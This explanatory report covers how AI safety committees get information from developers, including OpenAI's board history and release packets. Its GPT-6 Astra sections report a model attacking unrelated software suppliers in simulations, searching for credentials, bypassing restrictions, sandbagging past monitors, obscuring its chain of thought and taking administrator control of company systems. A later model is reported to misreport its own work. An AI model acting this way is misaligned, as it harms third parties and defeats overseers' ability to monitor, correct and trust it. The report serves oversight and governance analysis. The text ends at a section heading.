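# Information for AI safety committees and the limits set by developer confidentiality

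## Which committees oversee AI safety and why they depend on others for information

An AI safety committee is a standing body that oversees or advises on the safety decisions of a company that builds AI models, mainly whether to release a new model and how to respond when something goes wrong. Its members may be company directors, managers, trustees or outside experts. The committee works mostly from documents and briefings that the company prepares, and it can judge only the information it receives. Developers publish little about how these committees work in practice. Most of what outsiders know comes from company policies, court testimony and critics, and policies show what a company has promised, which may differ from what it does.

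### OpenAI's board in 2022 and 2023

The fullest public account of an oversight body that lacked information is about the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The nonprofit board oversaw a for-profit arm and had real power. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, though he returned within days. Several former directors have said that the board did not have a reliable picture of the company.

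Helen Toner, an OpenAI director when the company launched ChatGPT in 2022, said the board learned of the launch on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated this under oath in May 2026, in a video deposition for *Musk v. Altman*, in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused the company and its leaders of breaching a charitable trust. The Daily Journal reported her testimony that directors routinely went uninformed about major developments. According to Lopatto's (2026) courtroom notes, she was not surprised about ChatGPT because she was used to the board knowing little, and she concluded that Altman was not very keen to help the board oversee him.

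Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" over a release it had not been told about, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is hardly a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

A similar complaint concerned a test of GPT-4 in India, which went ahead before the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI, had reviewed the model. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists that deployment among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports more troubling testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at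 the time. She said in her deposition that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. Murati nonetheless wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his dismissal.

The former directors' more serious complaint was that they could not rely on what they were told. Tasha McCauley, who sat on the board from 2018 to 2023, testified to "real doubts" about whether they could trust what the chief executive told them, according to Piedmont Exedra. Two years earlier, Toner had alleged, as quoted in Fortune (2024), that Altman had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, which left it almost unable to tell how well they worked. She also called the chief executive the board's "main conduit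 to the company", in remarks that BGR reproduced. If that is right, the directors had little else to check his account against.

OpenAI disputes much of this. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, report that the company denied Musk's claims and argued that he had sued to harm a competitor after failing to gain control of OpenAI. When Musk's lawyer asked about the directors' accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said that he did not know of the accusations. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, he answered "I believe so" when asked whether he was completely trustworthy. OpenAI's lawyers also got Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee called by Musk's side, to concede that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better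 than that of xAI, Musk's own AI company.

The jury rejected the suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about a charitable trust, so the verdict does not settle how well Altman informed his directors. The account of the ChatGPT episode seems reliable, since Toner gave it twice, Zilis's testimony is consistent with it, and nobody disputed it in the replies above. It is much harder to tell whether anyone misled the board on purpose, because one side of a lawsuit assembled the testimony.

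### Four kinds of safety committee

OpenAI has since built a more formal structure, and other developers have built different ones. These bodies fall into four kinds: committees of a company's board, groups of managers, trusts outside the company's board, and advisory panels that cannot make decisions. The table gives one example of each. The board committee entries come mainly from OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), and the advisory panel entries from OpenAI's announcement of the committee's first version four months earlier (OpenAI, 2024). The entries for the management group and the trust draw on company policies quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

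| Kind of body | Example | Who sits on it | What it can decide | Who supplies its information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Safety and Security Committee (SSC), OpenAI | Directors; in September 2024 Zico Kolter (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman | It can hold back a release until the company addresses safety concerns | Company leadership, through briefings and regular reports, with some contact with safety and security staff |
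| Management group | Safety Advisory Group (SAG), OpenAI | Managers inside the company | Nothing final: it recommends, and leadership can act without it | Staff who compile reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards |
| Outside trust | Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), Anthropic | Trustees from outside the board | It elects some of Anthropic's directors; on safety policy and releases the company consults or informs it | Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer |
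| Advisory panel | Outside experts whom OpenAI retained in May 2024 | Security specialists, among them Rob Joyce and John Carlin | Nothing | The company and the committee that consult them |

When OpenAI formed the SSC in May 2024, its members included Altman, the chief scientist, and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. These members had direct access to the evidence, which must have helped the others, but they were also reviewing their own work. In September OpenAI announced an independent version of the committee, which had the authority to delay a launch and whose named members included neither Altman nor any of those staff. This plainly improved its independence, but its members now learn about a model mainly from leadership's briefings.

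Expertise on the committee can make up for some of this. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the SSC in September 2026. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he hoped to contribute expertise and that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing the company's practices by joining. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano will also be a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group, the company's commercial arm. A member who hears the commercial board's discussions may learn things that would be left out of a safety briefing, though how much depends on what the company lets an observer see.

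The SAG has much more direct access to the evidence. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for models with dangerous capabilities, the group reads the capability and safeguards reports, assesses the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place and recommends next steps. But leadership can decide without the SAG, so giving the group good information does not guarantee a good decision.

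Anthropic's reviewers are further removed from the models. Under the policy in force from May 2025, once management had decided to deploy a model, it sent that decision to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) before release, along with the safeguards report and any internal or external feedback. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, and these details may have changed.

The advisory panel is the loosest category. OpenAI described Joyce and Carlin as experts it would "retain and consult", which falls short of a standing panel with its own meetings and papers. Such advisers can be very useful to a committee, but they have no right to information beyond what their client chooses to show them.

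### Why management controls what a committee sees

All four bodies get their information from management, which runs or commissions the tests, keeps the results, employs the people who can interpret them and writes the summary. Management also usually wants the release to go ahead. Stelling and colleagues list competitive pressure to put speed ahead of safety among the features that make AI risk hard to manage, and the managers who feel that pressure prepare the papers these bodies receive.

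Some of this dependence exists at any company. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk as a paid expert on nonprofit governance, told the jury that a board oversees the officers who manage an organisation, and that one of its most important jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. The directors' main source of information may therefore be the person they are evaluating. Schizer said it was unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. His opinions about OpenAI rested on facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume, so they are better evidence of the standard a board should apply than of what happened at OpenAI.

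A summary can mislead a committee even if its writer is honest and every sentence is true. Anyone who summarizes a long evaluation leaves things out, and a manager who already believes the model is safe will leave out different things from one who doubts it. A committee that sees only the summary cannot tell which of these views the writer held.

There are good reasons for the SSC to use management's summaries, but not to rely on them alone. Management understands the models and a part-time director does not, so handing the SSC every test log would probably leave its members worse informed. A board that refused to believe anything its executives reported could not function. But in banking, aviation and nuclear power, boards also get information from internal auditors, whose job is to check management's account. Stelling and colleagues found no provision for internal audit of AI risk in seven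 of the twelve developers' policies they examined, including OpenAI's. OpenAI's promise that the SSC will have regular contact with safety and security teams is a partial substitute. How much it helps would depend on whether those staff can speak to the committee without their managers present, which the announcement does not cover.

### Three ways information fails a committee

A committee can lack information because nobody produced it, because somebody produced it and did not pass it on, or because it arrived in a form the committee could not use. Solving one of these problems does little to solve the others.

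The GPT-4 test in India shows that a committee can lack information because nobody has produced it. The Deployment Safety Board had not yet reviewed the model, so there was no finding for the directors to ask for. Raj mentions more recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents penetrated outside computer systems without the knowledge of the company's own researchers, and people cannot report what they do not know. Developers' published policies allow many such gaps. Nine of the twelve developers scored zero on committing to look for previously unknown kinds of risk, and seven scored 10% or less on committing to test models at regular intervals. The science is also part of the difficulty. Toner compared building AI models to alchemy and said that no clear-cut safety test exists, although she thought the methods of OpenAI's safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A right to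 see documents does not help when the work has not been done, so the committee needs the power to order it or to hold the release until someone has done it.

ChatGPT's launch was different because people inside OpenAI knew it was coming, but the information did not reach the board. By Murati's account, something similar happened one level down, when she was told something other than the legal team's actual position on whether the model needed review. Reporting lines that end below the board can keep information from directors even when no one acts in bad faith. Amazon's policy, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, sends evaluation results above its critical threshold to the senior vice-president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel, but not to the board. The natural remedies are written rules about what must be reported to the board and ways for staff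 to reach directors without going through the chief executive.

Committees also receive information that they cannot use to judge risk. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept, and their policies tend to use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. A director who reads that a model's remaining risk is acceptable therefore has nothing to check the claim against. Directors also need enough expertise to assess what they read. Campbell testified that she was concerned that the directors who joined OpenAI after November 2023 lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced. Better-defined thresholds and members with more expertise would help committees judge risk, but more documents probably would not.

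Toner's allegation about safety processes does not fit neatly into one category. By her account, the board did receive information, but it was wrong, so the accurate information had not reached the board. Once directors suspect that some reports are wrong, they cannot rely on the accurate ones either, because they cannot tell them apart.

### What developers' published policies promise

The December 2025 assessment by Stelling and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI is the most systematic comparison of these arrangements across companies. It covers the twelve developers that had published a frontier safety framework after committing to do so at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Such a framework is a policy on how the company identifies, assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The team scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power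 and aviation. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the matter, 50% means it gives decent information with important gaps, and 100% means it is exemplary. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for governance was 20%. A company that adopted the best governance provision published by any of its peers for each criterion would score 75%. The 55-point gap between that score and the median was the largest in the four areas assessed. The researchers tentatively interpret this to mean that good governance practices already exist but most developers have not adopted them. This seems right to me for committees, since board risk committees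 and internal auditors have existed for a long time.

 Banks have had both for a long time.

The researchers count three developers as having a board-level risk committee. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90%. The third, Anthropic, scored 25%. Its board approved the safety policy and received the capability and safeguards reports, but it had no designated risk committee, so counting it is generous. The other nine developers scored 10% or less. On having an oversight body outside the board, Anthropic scored 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, Google DeepMind scored 10%, and the remaining ten scored zero.

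A separate criterion covers how risk reports reach senior management and the board. OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 75% on it, Naver scored 10%, and xAI and Cohere scored zero. Naver's framework gives the board or a risk committee the final decision but contains almost nothing on how either would get the evidence to make it, so its 90% for board oversight is probably too generous.

The grades cover only published text, as the researchers acknowledge. A company will score too low if it is careful in practice but publishes little detail, and too high if it doesn't do what its document says. The researchers' example of the second problem is xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's properties and test results). Companies also get credit for having a committee, even one that works badly,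 so OpenAI's 90% would be the same whether its briefings to the SSC were frank or evasive. A smaller reservation is that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, one of the companies it graded, though it discloses this. The Anthropic scores also predate that company's February 2026 policy.

The law may narrow the gap between what developers write in their frameworks and what they do. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

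## The documents a committee needs before a model release

A release packet is the set of documents that a safety committee reads before a decision on a new model. It should cover what the model can do, how it could cause serious harm, how well the safeguards work, and whether anyone in the company disagrees with the conclusion. Most of this information begins as test results. Staff turn the results into reports, managers turn the reports into a recommendation, and the committee may see only the recommendation.

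### From test results to OpenAI's board

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets safeguard requirements for three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

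Testing starts with automated evaluations. For each one, OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff submit the scores to the SAG in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them. The SAG considers both the scores and how reliable the tests were. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that the model has not, or that more evidence is needed. To get more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which might be a laboratory study, an outside evaluation, or red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous behaviour out of the model.

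If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm and matches each to specific safeguards. It also covers how well those safeguards work, how much risk remains, and any notable limitations of the information. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing (which may delay the launch), or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest stronger ones.

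The SAG also considers how much risk other companies' models already pose. If a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model with weak protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. A committee should know if a recommendation relies on this clause, since the same safeguards might have failed the review before the competitor's release.

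OpenAI's leadership, which is the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports and information from leadership. The Preparedness Framework gives the board itself the power to reverse a decision, but does not require anyone to send the SSC the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report. Unless the SSC asks for them, it may learn about a model only after staff have chosen what to report, the SAG has reduced the reports to a recommendation, and leadership has decided how to present it.

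On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). No new version appears to have come out by late November, although the company's practice had moved on. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and from there to the public. It adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. That wording is weaker than the April 2025 text, under which the SAG reviews every release within the framework's scope. The SSC should find out whether the change is deliberate or just loose drafting in a blog post.

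### Anthropic's reports and the EU's Model Report

OpenAI notes in the framework that its two reports parallel the Capability and Safeguards Reports of Anthropic's earlier policy. Since February 2026 Anthropic has relied on Risk Reports, and it still sends certain safety documents to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. For a release decision, a Risk Report most needs to cover the particular model that the company wants to release. An excellent assessment of the company's overall risk could still leave trustees or directors unable to tell whether this model, with these safeguards, is safe enough.

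The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, calls for a Safety and Security Model Report on each of the most capable models. The developer has to describe the model, explain why it considers the risks acceptable, and say under what conditions that explanation would stop being true. It also has to document its evaluations and safeguards, with samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and include any reports from outside evaluators.

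The Model Report is quite close to what a board committee needs. The part about conditions is especially useful, because directors can learn from it what news should make them reopen a decision. The company already has to write the report for a regulator, the EU's AI Office, so a committee could ask for a copy with almost no extra work for the company.

*Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company's own process relates to these rules. OpenAI published it in May with a statement that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The newer framework covers released models and, in some cases, models in internal use that might get around human oversight. OpenAI therefore probably prepares much of the same evidence twice, once for its own reviewers and once for regulators. If the two versions differ on how serious a risk is, the SSC should hear about it.

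### What a summary can leave out

Summaries lose information, as a public example shows. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a system card, a public report on a model's tests and safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to roughly 250,000 characters, including appendices that OpenAI added later, and opens with the seven points that OpenAI considers most important. A busy director might read only those. The overview is fairly candid and includes the point that Astra has become harder to monitor, but it still leaves out a good deal.

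The most striking omission from the seven points is a finding by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI put Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra did things like attacking the suppliers of open-source software that had nothing to do with the exercise. It wrote malicious code and created fake identities to deceive developers. When AISI made it clearer that the internet was off limits, the number fell to 2 in 500. Yet the third point is that Astra is stronger at staying within its authorised scope.

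AISI's result is hard to interpret. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, and AISI was still studying whether this suspicion explained its behaviour. In a separate test, AISI found no instances of Astra sabotaging AI safety research. The result might therefore not have changed anyone's mind about the release, but directors who read only the summary could not have considered it.

A second problem is that the overview mostly compares Astra with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, it reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of coding work by OpenAI's staff. The body of the card gives the numbers, 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol across 54,218 tasks, and discloses that Astra got more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. In another test, Astra worked around warnings and access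 restrictions in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. That is a big improvement, but a committee can't judge from the comparison whether 19% is acceptable. A director would also need to know that the tests mostly covered low-stakes situations and ran without the extra safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, which makes the figure less alarming.

#### Weak and faulty tests

Scores in a table tend to look equally reliable even when some of the tests are much better than others. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company was concerned about contamination, where a model has seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws. This was the right response, and a committee should hear about both tests and why the second was built.

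Developers sometimes find problems only after release. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the original evaluation incorrectly. On 9 September, six days after launch, it had added more about the limitations of its alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The additions included a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. If the SSC's papers resembled the card as OpenAI first published it, the directors read the same favourable results with weaker caveats.

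In one of those results, Astra never attacked "honeypots", decoy targets that OpenAI planted to see whether the model would cheat on very hard hacking problems. Sol attacked them 55.4% of the time. But the test used only two kinds of decoy in one unusual setting, as OpenAI acknowledges. A packet can address this by including a sentence on each headline result's most important limitation and a list of the tests that failed, broke or produced unclear answers.

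#### How hard the testers tried

A model may have abilities that a test does not reveal. Testers can uncover more of them through elicitation, which includes giving the model better tools, using its most powerful settings, and testing a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's framework calls for all three methods and treats the results of any single round as a lower bound on what the model might do in the real world.

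Summaries for committees often leave out the words "lower bound". A Capabilities Report might say that testers working for a week with a certain set of tools did not get the model past the threshold, and a summary would turn this into "the model is below the threshold". Committees should worry about this most when the finding is reassuring. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, so it matters less if testers missed something in that area. Where the company finds a model to be below a threshold, how much effort the testers made may be the most important fact in the report.

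In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do. A newer difficulty is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without the monitors noticing when testers pushed it to evade them. This finding does not show that Astra sandbagged on its own initiative, but it makes a low score from a model like this weaker evidence of limited ability than it used to be.

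#### Which version the testers used

The model tested is often slightly different from the one customers get. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, tested what OpenAI calls a near-final, representative version of Astra. Gray Swan, a security company, tested a version with safeguards on, while OpenAI ran many of its alignment tests with the outer safeguards off. The cyber results OpenAI published before launch came from Astra with the special access OpenAI gives approved security researchers.

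It makes sense to test a model without its safeguards to find out how dangerous it could be, and with them to find out how safe the product is. But a summary that puts the two kinds of results side by side can mislead a committee. The committee needs a short table that gives the version, settings and safeguards for each major test, and a note of what changed between the last test and the release.

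#### Uncertainty and disagreement

Apollo's work also shows why a committee needs the qualifications attached to a result. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had just three days for its tests, and its fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read lasted only two of them. In 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest, Astra's reasoning also mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. That conclusion belongs in the packet in Apollo's own words, because even an honest manager could easily shorten it to "Apollo found low rates of deception".

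Staff dissent is even easier to lose. OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns about violations and requires the company to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, but it does not require the record to include minority views. The chair makes any final decisions needed for the SAG, so a group that split four to three could send up the same recommendation as a unanimous one. The committee would probably learn more from knowing that the head of the testing team opposes the release than from another ten pages of results.

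### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety-critical industries have long used them, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The idea behind applying them to AI is that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to build or release, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents the safety case as one way to do this.

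A safety case starts with a conclusion, such as "releasing this model does not create an unacceptable risk of severe cyber harm". It then breaks that conclusion into smaller claims that would together make it true and gives evidence for each. Readers can see which claims have weak support and what would follow if one of them were false. A normal test report leaves readers to work out for themselves what the results imply.

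OpenAI's Safeguards Report already provides part of what a committee needs. The framework suggests claims that the report might rely on, for example that malicious users cannot get past the model's refusals, that monitoring will catch those who do, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI can treat the risk as handled if at least one such claim adequately addresses every plausible known route to harm. This test does not cover routes that nobody has thought of.

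Astra's monitoring illustrates what the full structure would add. In the system card's overview, OpenAI says in one point that it is using monitoring widely and in the next that the model has become harder to monitor. A safety case would put the second point directly under the first, as evidence against it, and OpenAI would have to explain what makes up for the loss. OpenAI's answer is that it was confident in releasing Astra anyway because the model is better aligned than Sol.

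Alignment tests are less informative if the model knows it is being tested. Researchers check for this mainly by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there. So the case for alignment depends partly on the same evidence as the case for monitoring, and an unreliable chain of thought would weaken both.

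None of this shows that the release was a mistake. OpenAI's findings about evasion came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors, and it found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Refusals and access controls also protect against malicious users without depending on the chain of thought in the same way. But directors are unlikely to notice a safeguard's dependence on the chain of thought from two separate points in a list.

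#### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for writing safety cases before it trains its most advanced models. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports OpenAI's caveat that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models.

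Under the guidelines, several senior managers receive the safety case, and each can veto the training run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, they include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers who run the training would also be accountable for the safety case and any incident, including in their performance reviews. This arrangement is stronger than the SAG's, because the SAG can only make recommendations.

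The guidelines also provide for dissent, which is the most useful part for a board committee. The outline in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator thezvi, includes dissents, "pre-mortems" (exercises in which people imagine that a project has failed and try to explain why), and a check on whether the list of remaining risks is complete. A safety case needs something like this because the people who write it usually want to reach its conclusion. Without an organised search for flaws, it could become a more persuasive version of management's own summary.

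thezvi considers the guidelines a big improvement on current practice but would add the board to the people with a veto. He also doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Giving the board a veto over every training run would probably be too much, since these decisions come up often and directors are part-time. Sending the SSC the safety case and the dissents for the largest runs would be much more practical.

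By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, and outside organisations had agreed to carry out assessments to complement them, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI has also proposed something similar for the whole industry, which InfoCom describes in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass an agreed level of capability. The first test would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI left open who would enforce this, so for now the proposal does not affect what a committee receives.

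### A release packet for GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level, so the decision to release it is a good test of which documents a committee needs. OpenAI first warned about the model on 7 August 2026, when it determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

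On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had met the Critical threshold. A model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a general goal. Experts had watched Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and use them to take control of the computer running it. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control. OpenAI nevertheless judged the safeguards sufficient for release and launched the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

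The SSC reportedly cleared the release, but *Path to Astra* does not mention the SSC or the SAG, so it does not show what either body read or whether anyone objected. The table below therefore lists what a committee would have needed, based on OpenAI's own framework and the problems with summaries described above, which may differ from what the SSC received.

| Question for the committee | Document that would answer it | Is it public? |
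|---|---|---|
| What can Astra do, and which thresholds has it crossed? | Capabilities Report | The cyber finding and selected results are in *Path to Astra*; the report itself is internal |
| How hard did testers try to draw out its abilities? | Elicitation record, attached to the Capabilities Report | Partly: OpenAI's framework gives the general method and the system card some test settings |
| Which version did each test use, and what changed afterwards? | Version table | Partly: notes on individual tests in the system card |
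| How could the release cause severe harm, and what prevents it? | Safeguards Report | In summary, in *Path to Astra* |
| What counts as sufficient protection at the Critical level? | Written safeguards standard for Critical models | OpenAI's framework does not contain one, and neither does *Path to Astra* |
| Can monitors detect misbehaviour, and can staff stop it in time? | Monitorability results and response times | Partly: test findings in the system card, response targets in press reports |
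| What did outside testers find, and how much access did they have? | Their full reports | Summaries in the system card |
| What went wrong during development? | Incident reports | Partly |
| Who disagreed, and why? | Dissent record | No known public version |
| Why did the SAG and leadership recommend release? | SAG recommendation and leadership's written reasons | OpenAI's general reasoning is public; the SAG's record is internal |
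| Who gets access, and what would make the company withdraw it? | Release plan with conditions for a pause | The access plan is in *Path to Astra*; no full list of conditions accompanies it |

The public gets a reasonable picture of the test results but learns very little about how people weighed them. This is roughly what one would expect, because under its framework OpenAI commits to publishing the tests and the reasoning behind a release, with redactions where necessary, but to sharing a summary of the SAG's recommendation only with employees. The last column matters more to outsiders than to directors, since the SSC can ask for much more than the public can. Directors can still use it to check whether their own papers contain anything that an outsider could not have read on the company's website.

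The most serious gap is the lack of a safeguards standard for Critical models. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. The same document requires the company to halt further development of such a model until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. Astra reached the Critical level in September 2026, while the update was apparently still under way.

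In the meantime, OpenAI paused parts of Astra's training, isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system in which staff should pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. These measures are substantial, and the company may well have written an internal standard without publishing it. The SSC should have insisted on reading such a standard before the launch, because without one directors could not check the claim that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

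In tests of attempts to trick the models, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still go through classifiers, which are separate systems that look for dangerous requests, and then further monitoring and account checks. Whether these defences are good enough together depends on how many attacks get past all of them and how much damage one of those attacks could do. The Safeguards Report should include estimates of both, which are more useful to a committee than the refusal rate.

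The packet should also describe incidents, even those that seem to have little to do with the release. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*, an experimental version of Astra gained administrator-level control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure during testing, and staff did not notice immediately. This bears directly on the claim that monitoring will catch unauthorised actions. If OpenAI fixed the problem before launch, the packet should contain the evidence that the fix works.

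Altman told reporters that the White House had reviewed Astra under a voluntary process and that officials had asked for no changes to its safety measures. This would reassure a careful director only if they also knew what the officials had tested, how much time they had, and whether they could have found a problem.

A packet with all eleven items could run to hundreds of pages, and most directors would not read it closely. A summary of perhaps five pages, with the full reports attached, would be better. It would give the decision management wants, the strongest evidence against it, the main uncertainties and any dissent. Someone other than the person who wants the launch should write the summary, or at least the head of testing should confirm that it represents the results fairly.

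### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than a month after Astra's launch, OpenAI said that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted by thezvi, that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. She said that it was also more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes with outside tools that might be unsafe. Researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business and said that the model would not have been good for users.

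This is encouraging because bad results reached people who could act on them and did, at some commercial cost. Neither the SAG nor the SSC appears in the quoted passages, so it is unclear whether either took part in the decision or whether leadership decided first.

A committee needs a written limit on how much misbehaviour is acceptable at a given level of capability, and a comparison with the previous model cannot replace it. OpenAI released Astra, which did better than Sol on most alignment tests, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than Astra on two important measures. Both decisions fit a rule that each model should behave at least as well as the one before. OpenAI has not said that it uses such a rule, and it would be a poor one for a safety committee to accept because it ignores capability. Astra is much better than Sol at breaking into computers, so the total risk could be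 higher even if Astra misbehaves half as often.

The SSC should get the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra even though it has no release to approve. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it for future versions of GPT-6. Directors reviewing the next candidate will need to know what was wrong with this one, and whether the company found the cause or just trained the model until the tests no longer detected the problem.

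## When papers arrive and how a release briefing works

A release packet helps directors only if they have time to read it and ask questions before they decide. Most boards allow for this by sending papers out a fixed number of days before the meeting. This is harder for AI companies than for most others, because a model can change after testing and the launch date may be only days away.

### Ordinary board practice

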